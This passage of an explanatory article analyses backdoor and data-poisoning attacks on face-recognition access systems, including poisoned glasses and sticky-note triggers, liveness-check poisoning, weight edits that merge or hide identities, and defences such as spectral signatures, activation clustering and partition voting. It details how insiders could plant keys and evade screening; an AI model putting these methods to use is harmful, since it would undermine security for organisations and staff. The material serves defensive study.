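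One possible reason is image size. DeepID takes images of 47 × 55 pixels, in which a thin frame almost disappears, while VGG-Face takes images of 224 × 224. Another is that the real photographs may share features besides the glasses. If Chen and colleagues took them all with one camera in one room, the network could have learned to respond partly to the lighting or background. Photographs of the same friends in the other pair of glasses would show whether it had. Chen and colleagues report a wrong-key rate of 0% for the physical test but do not describe the wrong keys.

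Five photographs per person measure the success rate very coarsely, in steps of 20 percentage points, so 80% and 40% differ by only two photographs. With one-sided 95% confidence limits, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, and one success out of five with a rate as low as 1% or as high as 66%. The real uncertainty is larger because the five photographs show the same face in the same glasses.

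However, a low success rate gives a door little protection. An attacker who gets in from one angle in five can turn his head and try again, and a camera that analyses video may try many frames automatically. The test shows that ordinary glasses can work as a key on a new face, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how often they would.

### From a list of names to stored templates

Chen and colleagues sent cropped faces straight to a closed-set classifier. Current systems have more steps, and they decide in a different way. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, describe the usual sequence:

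1. A detector finds the face in the picture and marks its landmarks, such as the eyes.
2. An alignment step rotates and scales the face so that the eyes are always in the same place.
3. A liveness check, also called antispoofing, decides whether the camera sees a living person or a printed photograph or screen.
4. A feature extractor turns the aligned face into a face embedding, a list of 512 numbers in their experiments.
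5. A matcher compares the embedding with a template, the embedding that the system stored when the employee enrolled.

Let e(x) be the embedding of image x and t_j the template of employee j, both scaled to length 1. The system accepts x as employee j if

e(x) · t_j ≥ τ

The product on the left is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and τ is a threshold the owner chooses. The false match rate is the share of impostor comparisons that pass this test without an attack.

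Training moves the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people farther apart. Because such a system is open-set, a company can download an extractor and use it without training anything on photographs of its staff.

### What becomes of the target label

In such a system, the model no longer outputs a name, so the attacker's target label has to become something else.

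For an input-instance key, suppose the insider again adds copies of his own photograph under the name of the head of IT. The copies can pull the photograph towards the head of IT's embedding only if the training set contains the head of IT, as it may when a company fine-tunes the extractor on its own staff. With a downloaded extractor trained on celebrities, the insider's photograph would move towards some celebrity, who has no template at the door.

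The liveness check is a second obstacle. To show a camera a near-copy of the original photograph, the attacker has to hold up a print or a screen, and the check is designed to reject both.

With a pattern key, the attacker poisons the extractor so that it maps all faces with the pattern to one region of the embedding space, which takes the place of the target label. An accomplice who works for the company enrols while wearing the pattern, which puts the accomplice's template in that region. Anyone who wears the pattern then matches the accomplice. Le Roux and colleagues call this an all-to-one attack.

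The attacker thus gets the accomplice's access rights rather than those of any manager he chooses, and the door log shows the accomplice's name. The closed-set attack needed only one insider on the data team, whereas this one needs someone to poison a model and someone with useful access to enrol wearing the glasses, though the same person could do both.

### One poisoned component in a complete system

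Le Roux and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in one component still works in a complete recognition system. They combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors into 20 systems. Their test set had 4,096 images of 256 people. Half the images showed live faces and half showed spoofs, such as photographs of printed faces.

Le Roux and colleagues first tested the components separately. Poisoned detectors responded to the pattern in up to 99.6% of cases, and poisoned liveness checks accepted 99.9% to 100% of the spoofs that carried it. When the poisoned samples had false labels, poisoned extractors matched two different people nearly 100% of the time if both wore the same pattern. The attack required only poisoned data, while an earlier attack on this kind of extractor also required control over the loss function.

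For the complete system, they defined a survival rate:

survival rate = share of faces detected × share accepted as live × share of pairs matched

The last factor counts pairs of different people who both carry the pattern. The table gives results for one of the 20 systems.

| Poisoned component | Pattern | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, shifted landmarks | sine wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
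| Detector, invented faces | sine wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Liveness check | sine wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Extractor | small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor | sine wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |

The sine wave is a faint pattern of stripes over the whole face, and the glasses are the ones Chen and colleagues used, fitted over the eyes.

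The detector attacks work indirectly. In the landmark attack, the poisoned samples have landmarks rotated by 30 degrees, so the alignment step turns the face the wrong way when the pattern is present. This distorts the insider's and the attacker's faces in the same way, and an unpoisoned extractor then produces similar features for both. In the other attack, the detector reports a face where there is only a printed pattern. The system enrols the pattern as if it were a person and later matches it with itself.

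A backdoor in the extractor, the component that identifies people, was less effective than one in the detector. Its trigger, a small square of random pixels on the cheek, made different people match 97.8% of the time, but the liveness check accepted only a fifth of the faces that carried it. The patch made faces look unnatural, and the liveness check had learned to reject such faces, although it had no built-in defence against backdoors.

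The survival rate counts detection and the liveness check only once, so it describes an attacker whose accomplice has already enrolled. The accomplice's enrolment has to pass them too. If enrolment used the same automatic checks and allowed a single attempt, the 19.8% for the small patch would fall to about 4%. The drop would be much smaller if the accomplice could try repeatedly or enrol with a sympathetic colleague's help.

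Le Roux and colleagues also added an image-quality check before the liveness check. With a poisoned extractor, survival rates were then 51.3% for the small patch and 29.8% for the sine wave. Without the quality check, the small patch's rate was 19.8%. An extra filter cannot let more faces through, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, and comparing them doesn't show how much a quality check helps.

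### How much of the effect comes from poisoning

Backdoors only partly explain the high survival rates, because a pattern that covers much of the face also makes an ordinary extractor more likely to match different people. In the three rows of the table with a poisoned liveness check, the extractor was clean, but it still matched 62.5% of the pairs in which two different people wore the same glasses and 89.6% of those with the same sine wave.

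Multiplying the sine wave's rates for detection (94.2%), acceptance as live (79.4%) and matching (89.6%) gives an estimated success rate of about 67% against a system with no poisoned component. With a poisoned extractor, the rate was 71.3%, so the poisoning added only about four points. The estimate is rough because the 89.6% comes from spoofs and the other two figures from live faces. For the small patch, the same calculation gives less than 1% without poisoning, compared with 19.8% with it, so the patch's success depends almost entirely on the backdoor.

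An attack called FIBA poisons no model. It uses a mask-like pattern computed to give everyone who wears it a similar embedding. An accomplice enrols wearing the mask, so the attacker corrupts only the stored template. When Le Roux and colleagues tested FIBA on their clean system, 97.1% of pairs matched, and the survival rate was 23.6%.

Biggio and colleagues studied poisoned templates in 2012 and 2013, before anyone described backdoors in deep networks. Tampering with templates can be simple. Guo and colleagues describe a typical door at which the user enters a PIN and the system fetches the face enrolled under it. An insider who can write to that database could store a friend's face under the head of IT's PIN. The friend would then match the stored face without any backdoor, poisoned samples or retraining. In a template system, the enrolment database therefore needs at least as much protection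 as the training photographs, which are the records to protect in a closed-set system.

### A sticky note on two different days

The results in the table come from edited images, but Le Roux and colleagues also tried several patterns in front of a webcam. The pattern for invented faces, printed on white paper, had a survival rate above 95% when the insider and the attacker used the same pattern. The pattern for shifted landmarks was less reliable, and the detector flickered between correct and false landmarks. Le Roux and colleagues did not calculate a survival rate for it.

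Their most informative test used a beige sticky note held in the hand. They took 20 photographs of the note at different angles and used them to poison an extractor. The attack succeeded every time on edited images. They then photographed ten people with the note, in nine sessions over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs of faces per day.

The survival rate was about 70% when both photographs in a pair came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The attack also failed when a hand covered two or more sides of the note or when someone had drawn on it, so the extractor seems to have learned to detect clean edges and a large beige area.

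The lower figure is the relevant one for a door, because the accomplice enrols once and the attacker arrives days or months later, in different light and perhaps at a different camera. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they took the training and test photographs for their 2017 glasses test on different days, so it does not show whether the attack still works after such a delay. Glasses may work more reliably than a hand-held note because they sit in a fixed place on the face, but confirming this would require a test over several days.

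The share of poisoned samples an attack needs also seems to differ for an extractor. Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poisoned share of the training set for the small patch. At 0.05%, the attack still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on all seven test collections. At 0.01%, it failed, with success rates of 0.4% to 4.2%. Chen and colleagues had reached about 90% success with a share close to 0.01%, 57 samples among 600,000.

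Le Roux and colleagues trained in batches of 1,024 images, so at a poisoning rate of 0.01% only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned image. They suggest that the attack failed because the extractor forgot the pattern between those batches. This cannot be a general rule, because the attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded with 57 poisoned samples, which supplied only about ten of the 115,470 images in a training round. Unless their batches were enormous, most of them had no poisoned image either. The two experiments used different patterns, networks and types of training, and any of these could explain the different results, so 0.05% may not be a safe limit for other systems.

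### Poisoning the liveness check with correct labels

A poisoned liveness check can help an attacker who has no accomplice. Suppose the check gives the target label "live" to a certain picture of the head of IT on a phone screen. The rest of the system then works normally, and a clean extractor will match the picture to the head of IT's template because it shows him.

Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, built an attack that comes close to this. The key is one chosen spoof image, so it resembles an input-instance key. They used a network to hide the spoof's features in photographs of living people with almost no visible change. The altered photographs kept their correct label, "live", and replaced genuine live images, so the number of images per class did not change.

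| Training data | Liveness check | Injection rate | Average error before | Average error after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, trained on prints and tested on screens | STDN | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| SiW, varied poses and expressions | PatchNet | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, new cameras | PatchNet | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

SiW and OULU-NPU are collections of videos of live and spoofed faces. STDN and PatchNet are published liveness checks. The average error is the mean of the error rate on spoofed faces and the error rate on live faces.

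Iwamatsu and colleagues report that the error rate in the first setting rose from 12.68% to 19.06%, though they write that it hardly changed. An owner who knew the expected error rate might notice the increase. In the other two settings, the error rate fell slightly.

The attack's main weakness is its high injection rates. A supplier who delivers the whole training set or a finished liveness check could poison half the data, but an insider who slips five or 50 photographs into a collection could not. Such a supplier is a realistic danger because companies often buy the liveness check rather than build it, but is a different attacker from the one in the 2017 paper.

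Iwamatsu and colleagues also tested only the liveness check. They did not show whether the spoof would then match the right template, though their method does not alter the face in it. A match is more doubtful with Le Roux and colleagues' small patch, because an attacker would have to stick it on a printed photograph of the victim, where it might disturb the match with the victim's clean template. Their survival rate covers pairs in which both faces carry the pattern, so it does not apply to this case.

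### A face that matches everyone

The attack by Guo and colleagues goes further than either of the 2017 strategies. The attacker aims to match every enrolled person, including people who enrol after the attack, by showing his own face, without glasses or an accomplice. The attack has no target label in the usual sense, because he chooses the victim at the door by entering that person's PIN.

The system Guo and colleagues attacked learns the comparison itself. It computes features for two faces, takes the difference between the two sets of features and passes it through two further layers, which output the probability that both faces show the same person. The system trains on pairs of photographs labelled "same" or "different". In a small share of the pairs, they replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and set the label to "same".

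Three of the researchers took turns as the attacker. Each supplied ten photographs for training and three for testing, with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds and poses. Guo and colleagues compared each test photograph with 5,749 enrolled people from LFW, a standard collection of face photographs.

| Poisoned pairs | Success with one photograph | Success within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.55% to 1.78% | 1.52% to 2.68% |
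| 1% | 56% to 79% | 84% to 86% |
| 2% | 82% to 97% | 95% to 99% |
| 3% | 85% to 98% | about 99% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs was 94.51% for the clean network and between 93.14% and 94.36% for the poisoned ones. Repeated tries helped, but less than they would have if they were independent. With 1% of pairs poisoned, one researcher's three photographs succeeded 79%, 56% and 73% of the time. At least one of the three succeeded 86% of the time, compared with about 97.5% for independent tries. The least successful photograph showed the face from the side, while most training photographs were frontal.

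The five-sample experiment left open whether a backdoor taught with photographs of a face responds to new photographs of that face. Here it did, but the conditions were quite different. The attacker controlled the training and used ten varied photographs instead of copies of one. Training also repeated the photographs far more often. The training set had more than 20 million pairs, so 1% is over 200,000 pairs, all made from ten pictures.

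Le Roux and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with extractors whose output goes to a fixed comparison. They tried to get faces carrying a pattern to match many ordinary enrolled people, but the success rate never exceeded 15.2%. It was highest for the networks that had learned their normal task worst.

Geometry offers an explanation. Suppose the templates of n people are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of unrelated faces in a space with 512 dimensions. If an embedding of length 1 has a cosine of at least τ with every one of them, then

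n · τ² ≤ 1

because the squares of its cosines with perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. With a threshold of 0.3, a single embedding can match at most 11 people. A learned comparison has no such limit, since its last layers can output "same" for one face regardless of the other. A buyer should therefore ask whether a system compares embeddings by a fixed formula or with a trained network.

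### Changing the weights for chosen people

An attacker can also target particular people without poisoning data. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (*Facial Misrecognition Systems*, 2023) edited the last layer of a trained extractor so that it made errors only on people they had chosen. In their scenario, the attacker downloads a public network, edits it and publishes the result as an improved version. He needs some photographs of the chosen people, but he doesn't need to have training data, train the network or know who will enrol.

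The last layer multiplies its input by a matrix W to produce the embedding. Zehavi and colleagues replaced W with PW, where

P = I − u uᵀ

The vector u has length 1, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. P removes the part of each embedding that lies along u and keeps the rest. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so removing one takes very little from most people's embeddings.

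To hide a person, the attack removes u, the average direction of that person's embeddings. This direction is what the photographs of the person have in common. Only the differences between the photographs remain, and these point in unrelated directions, so the system no longer recognises two photographs of the person as the same face. This would lock an employee out at a door, or let someone pass a watchlist camera unnoticed.

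To merge two people with average directions v₁ and v₂, Zehavi and colleagues chose u along the difference v₁ − v₂. Removing the component along u sends both v₁ and v₂ to the point halfway between them. If v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, that point is about 0.71 from the origin. The matcher compares only angles, and a given distance between two photographs makes a wider angle nearer the origin, so some pairs would miss the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues corrected this by stretching the space by about √2 along the shared direction.

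The edits were tested on FaceNet, a widely used feature extractor, using one set of photographs to compute the edit and others to measure its effect. Each average in the table covers 100 attacks on randomly chosen people. SLLFW is a version of LFW in which the photographs of different people look alike, so its threshold is stricter.

| Extractor's training data | Test collection | Hiding one person | Merging two people |
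|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 99.53% | 67.52% |

Accuracy for everyone else fell by at most 0.19 percentage points. The edit works even when the two people look different. After one merger, photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched 98.47% of the time. One network can also hold several edits. With ten people hidden, each stayed hidden at least 96.39% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%.

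The stricter threshold made merging harder but hiding easier. When the system controls a door, a false match is the greater danger, which is a reason to set the threshold using look-alike faces. This is only a partial remedy, because at least two thirds of the photographs still matched.

Merging lets the insider from the earlier examples pass as the head of IT with his own face, which is what he wanted from an input-instance key. He edits the extractor so that it merges their two faces, and the head of IT enrols in the normal way. The insider then walks up to the camera with a bare face. He passes the liveness check because his face is real, and a guard who asks visitors to take off their glasses does not stop him. The table compares the ways of tying a backdoor to one person.

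| Attack | What the attacker must control | Images that work | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, input-instance key | five mislabelled training images | one photograph and near-copies | 100% |
| Guo and colleagues | the whole training process | new photographs of the attacker | 56% to 98% |
| Zehavi and colleagues, merged identities | the finished network's last layer | new photographs of either person | 68% to 95% on average |

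The attacks that work with new photographs require much more access than the input-instance-key attack. None of the three experiments used a complete system with a liveness check, and Zehavi and colleagues tested photographs from the internet rather than images from a door camera. Those photographs vary in pose and lighting, so they still approximate a live face better than one picture with added noise does.

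Reviewing every training photograph would not reveal the weight edit, because the attacker adds no photographs. Retraining the last layer on the company's own data may weaken or remove the edit, though Zehavi and colleagues did not test this. A company that uses a downloaded extractor unchanged relies entirely on the source of the file being trustworthy.

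## Screening the training data before training

The owner of a training set can check it before training the model to be deployed. The simplest checks use only the labels or the pixel values. In 2017, Chen and colleagues tried one check of each kind against their own attacks, and neither worked.

### Counting labels and removing outliers

Every poisoned sample is labeled with the target's name, so an attack raises the number of images in that class. In an average class of 468 images, five copies of one photograph raise the count by 1%, and 57 photographs of people in glasses raise it by 12%. Neither increase would stand out in the 2017 face dataset, because some people had far more images than others before poisoning.

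Counting works better when a company takes the same number of photographs of every employee. If everyone has 20, a folder with 25 looks odd, and one with 77 is obvious. If the numbers vary, the owner can compare each count with the one in the last approved version of the dataset.

For the other check, Chen and colleagues averaged all the training images into one mean image, measured how far each image was from it, and removed the furthest 5%, about 30,000 images. This filter removed none of the poisoned samples from the two datasets they tested, one poisoned with an input-instance key and the other with faint glasses.

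A noisy copy of an ordinary face photograph is about as far from the mean image as the original. Suppose the pixel values in a photograph typically differ from the mean image by 50 levels. The noise that Chen and colleagues added has a typical size of 2.9 levels and is unrelated to the picture, so the copy's pixels typically differ from the mean by √(50² + 2.9²), or about 50.08 levels, an increase of less than 0.2%. Only the copy's label is wrong, and the filter does not use labels.

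The faint glasses also have little effect on an image's distance from the mean. With a blend ratio of 0.2, a pixel under the frame keeps 80% of the face's difference from the mean and gains 20% of the glasses' difference, which can even bring the image closer to the mean. Background and lighting affect many more pixels, so the filter mostly removes unusually dark or bright images.

Vassilev and colleagues describe an older method that excludes a training sample if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This method would miss a backdoor because a backdoor barely changes accuracy.

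### Searching for near-duplicates

The remaining checks before training examine what the photographs show. The figures below for these checks are calculations, not test results, and assume a class of 468 genuine photographs of the head of IT, to which an insider has added either five noisy copies of a stranger's photograph or 57 photographs of different people wearing the same glasses.

Two noisy copies of one photograph typically differ by about four levels per pixel value. A search for duplicates would miss them unless it tolerated small differences. A class of 473 images has about 112,000 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly.

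Whether the group looks suspicious depends on the other photographs. The 2017 dataset had about two videos per person, so each class contained many nearly identical frames. The owner would have to look for a small group of near-duplicates that doesn't resemble any other images under the same name. In a company that photographs its staff on separate occasions, five near-duplicates would be conspicuous.

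The 57 people in glasses are all different, so a search within the class finds no matches. A search across all names could still find a colleague's photograph under both his own name and the head of IT's. This works only if the insider used pictures that also appear elsewhere in the dataset, perhaps without the glasses, rather than photographs of outsiders.

### Comparing each face with the others under its name

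A more direct check tests whether all the photographs under one name show the same person. The owner takes a face-recognition model that comes from a trusted source and has never been trained on the suspect data, and uses it to compute an embedding of every photograph. The owner then calculates each photograph's median similarity to the others with the same label.

Each copy of the stranger's photograph closely matches the other four copies but not the 468 genuine photographs, so its median similarity is low. The median is also low for each of the 57 photographs of people in glasses. The glasses may make those people look alike even to an unpoisoned model, as Le Roux and colleagues found, but the genuine photographs far outnumber theirs and so determine the median.

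The comparison can fail in a small class. If the head of IT has 20 genuine photographs and the insider adds 57 poisoned ones, the poisoned photographs are the majority, and the genuine ones may look like the outliers. The owner can avoid this by comparing every image with a reference photograph that someone took after checking the employee's identity in person.

False alarms are the main difficulty in detecting five copies. If the check wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs, that is about 6,000 images in the whole dataset, or nearly five per person. Five poisoned samples would bring the head of IT's total to about ten, but around 28 of the 1,283 people would reach ten by chance, even if the errors were independent and everyone had the average number of photographs. The 57 images of people in glasses would bring his total to about 62, which would stand out. A better way to find the five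 copies is to look among the flagged images for several that show the same stranger.

In the closest test, Turner and colleagues used a trusted classifier to find about a fifth of the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. A good face model has an easier task because it only has to decide whether two photographs show the same person. However, the comparison does not detect clean-label poisoning, in which every face is labelled with the correct name. It also fails if someone has edited the trusted model to treat the insider and the head of IT as the same person.

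*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes a related check, Deep k-NN, for clean-label attacks on a single input. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space. The five copies could defeat this check because each has the other four as neighbours, all with the same false label. If the person in the photograph is enrolled, his correctly labelled photographs can outnumber those four copies once the check considers at least nine neighbours. A stranger has no photographs under his own name, so the remaining neighbours may have many different labels, and the false label may still be the most common.

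### Looking at the photographs

Anyone who knows the head of IT would easily notice the 57 strangers, even if the glasses are too faint to see. The five copies are easier to overlook in a folder of 473 images, particularly if the stranger resembles him. Sorting the images by similarity would put the copies side by side.

At two seconds per image, reviewing all 600,000 images would take about 333 hours, but an average folder would take 16 minutes. An attacker gains most from impersonating someone with wide access, so the owner could review just the folders of the 50 most privileged employees, which would take about 13 hours.

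Software can help the reviewer but can't yet replace one. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) uses vision-language models, which process images together with text, to search for triggers in face photographs. Its table of verdicts lists some photographs as clean in one column and poisoned in another, so a single automated verdict justifies inspecting a photograph but not deleting it.

### Spectral signatures

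Two well-known methods look for poisoned samples in the features of a trained network. The owner trains a network on the suspect data, uses it to screen the images, and then trains the final model on those that remain.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume that the poisoned samples under a label form a small group whose features differ from those of the genuine samples. Their method has five steps:

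1. Train a network on the whole dataset.
2. For each label, compute the features R(xᵢ) of every image in one of the last layers, and subtract their average R̂.
3. Find the direction v in which these features vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores from every label, one and a half times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned samples, and train again from scratch.

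Let ε be the poisoned share of a class and Δ the difference between the average features of the poisoned and genuine samples. The poisoned group adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If this is larger than the natural variance in every direction, v points roughly towards the poisoned group and its images get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups almost completely if

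‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction and ε is less than one half. A smaller group must therefore be further from the genuine images. The proof assumes unlimited data. The finite-data version would require tens of thousands of images under one name for the five copies and about 5,000 for the 57 people in glasses, assuming 64 features and a value of one for an unspecified constant. A face dataset will rarely meet that condition, although the method may still work without the guarantee.

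Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In most tests, the method removed all or nearly all of them, and retraining reduced the attack's success rate to about the level of an untampered model. In the worst case, it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. That attack had succeeded only 74.2% of the time before screening, and its success rate fell to 2.0% after retraining. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one varied class, but it failed when they applied it to raw pixels instead of features.

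The owner does not know which label the attacker chose, so the method removes images from every class. To allow for five poisoned samples, it removes about eight images per person, nearly 2% of the face dataset. To allow for 57, it removes about 86 per person, or 18% of the dataset, which would leave only about four images of a person who started with 90.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018; not the team behind the 2017 attacks) starts from a similar idea. A poisoned network recognises the head of IT by his face and a poisoned sample by its trigger, so the two should produce different activations (the outputs of the network's internal units).

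The owner records the activations in the last hidden layer for every image and sorts them by label. For each label, the owner compresses each image's activations to ten numbers and divides the images into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each image in the cluster with the nearest average. K-means returns two clusters even when all the images are genuine, so the owner still has to decide whether one cluster is poisoned.

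One way to tell whether a class is poisoned is to compare the sizes of its two clusters. In tests, most clean classes split fairly evenly, and the most uneven split was 70% to 30%, while classes with 15% poisoned data usually split 85% to 15%. Another way is to compute the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the two clusters are separated, but the scores of clean and poisoned classes can overlap. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found extensive overlap for backdoor patterns that had arisen without poisoning.

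In the 2018 experiments, the most reliable way to test whether a suspicious cluster was poisoned was to train a new model without it and use that model to classify the cluster's images. Let l be the number of images that receive their recorded label and p the number that receive the most common other label. The cluster counts as poisoned if l/p is below 1.

This rule suits an attack whose poisoned images come from one class or a few. In a face dataset, the new model could give the 57 people in glasses 57 different names, so p would be about 1. If it still classified two of them as the head of IT, the ratio would be 2 and the rule would accept the cluster as genuine. The model should give most of the five copies the same label, so the rule may work better for them if they form their own cluster.

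With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from genuine images of handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when raw pixels were clustered instead. On traffic signs, the accuracy was 100% with 15% or 33% of the class poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also merged several classes into one and drew poisoned images from up to three classes, and the accuracy stayed near 100%. In all these tests, at least 10% of the class was poisoned, far more than the 1% that five copies make up in an average face class.

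### How large and how distinct the group must be

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the poisoned group matters. If genuine features follow a bell-shaped distribution, splitting them in half reduces the variance within clusters by about 0.64σ². Splitting off the poisoned group reduces it by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², so k-means should separate that group only if this second reduction is larger. The table gives the distance ‖Δ‖ that each method would need. The calculation ignores the compression to ten numbers.

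| | Five copies of one photograph | 57 people in the same glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| Distance for the proved guarantee of spectral signatures | 24σ | 7.4σ |
| Distance at which v should point to the group | about 10σ | about 3.2σ |
| Distance at which k-means should split off the group | about 8σ | about 2.6σ |

Both methods should therefore find pattern keys more easily, because the network's learned response to the glasses sets the 57 images apart from the genuine ones. The five copies have nearly identical features, but because there are so few, they would have to lie about three times as far from the genuine images to be found. A network that has memorised them may not place them that far away.

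In a single-author preprint from September 2026, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a bright square as the trigger. The table shows averages over five runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The second column follows from the class sizes.

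| Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success rate | AUROC of spectral signatures | Poisoned images that clustering flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |

The fall in AUROC from 0.934 to 0.811 mostly reflects how Tamang ranked images within each class. With that ranking, even perfect separation would give at most about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 in the three rows. The result of 0.545, however, is a failure to separate poisoned images from clean ones. When half the class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it and get similar scores.

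Clustering failed in the last row because Tamang flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. Without such a limit, the method would flag part of every clean class. Even with the limit, clustering flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of all images in two of the five runs on clean data.

A small company could run into the same problem. If there are 20 genuine photographs of the head of IT and the insider adds 57 poisoned ones, the smaller cluster would contain the genuine photographs, and an owner who deleted it would keep only the poisoned ones.

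Subtle patterns and correct labels also weaken these methods. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering features separates the groups poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures against their clean-label attack, with 100 poisoned images in the target class. They told the method which class to search and let it flag 135 images, but it found none of the poisoned images in most tests and about half of them in one.

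Both methods have worked against pattern keys with false labels over a range of poisoned shares that includes around 10%, but on objects, digits and traffic signs rather than 1,283 faces. No comparable evidence shows that they can find five copies in a class of 473. Vassilev and colleagues also conclude that screening works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data.

### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

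The owner can limit how much each poisoned sample affects the result without having to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts and trains one classifier on each. The system outputs the label that receives the most votes from these classifiers.

A fixed formula, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, decides which part an image goes into. Adding a photograph therefore does not move any others, and it can change only one classifier and one vote. If that vote switches from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two. With n_c votes for the winner and n_r for the runner-up, the answer cannot change as long as the number of added samples is at most

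⌊(n_c − n_r) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead counts as one vote smaller. A lead of 40 thus protects an answer against 20 added samples, or 19 if the runner-up wins ties. This covers the five copies but not the 57 people in glasses, who would require a lead of 114 or 115. Since the lead cannot exceed k, the owner would need at least that many classifiers.

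The guarantee holds for any added samples, but it only preserves the answer that the classifiers would have given without poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors only if the attack would fail without any poisoned training data. For example, if unpoisoned classifiers already mistake anyone in large sunglasses for the head of IT, the vote also preserves that mistake.

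A stranger's face causes a similar problem. The classifiers have no correct name for him, so their votes may scatter. With 100 classifiers, the leading name might get six votes and the head of IT five. That one-vote lead guarantees nothing. Five noisy copies that fall into different parts could give the head of IT five more votes, enough to win.

The owner could prevent this by opening the door only if one name gets more than half of the votes. In the example, the five copies would raise the head of IT's total to at most ten of 100. The 57 people in glasses could still produce a majority with 100 classifiers, but not with 200 if the head of IT would otherwise have fewer than 44 votes. This rule follows from how the votes work, whereas Levine and Feizi's guarantee is about the lead.

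The disadvantage is that each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives some results. Its last column shows how many training samples an attacker could add or remove while the method still guaranteed a correct answer for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Classes | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Guarantee for half of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 samples |
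| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 samples |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 samples |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 samples |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 samples |

More parts allow larger leads, but the classifiers become less accurate and disagree more often. With 100 parts, each traffic-sign classifier had about nine images per class, and accuracy dropped to 55.90%. The 2017 face dataset would be down to nine images per person with only 50 parts, and it has 30 times as many classes. If a company with 20 photographs per employee used 20 parts, about a third of the classifiers would have no photograph of the head of IT.

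*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training sample to train several classifiers in a controlled way and proves stronger guarantees than the original method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true and the individual classifiers need as few samples as possible to learn.

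For a door system, this favours a feature extractor trained on clean outside data, with only a small final layer trained on each part. Levine and Feizi's proof still holds for this design, because each added photograph would affect only one final layer. They also tested a version that learns features from all the images without their labels. It was 97.09% accurate on traffic signs with 50 parts, but it guards only against changed labels and assumes the images are trustworthy. An insider who adds photographs violates that assumption, so the feature extractor has to be trained on data he cannot tamper with.

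### Controlling who can add photographs

The training set is better protected against both kinds of key, whatever the poisoned samples look like, if no one on the data team can both add images and choose their labels. Cinà and colleagues recommend letting only trusted people change and validate training data and keeping an audit trail of what each person does. They also suggest randomising who collects data, when and where, so that one untrustworthy person has less control over the result.

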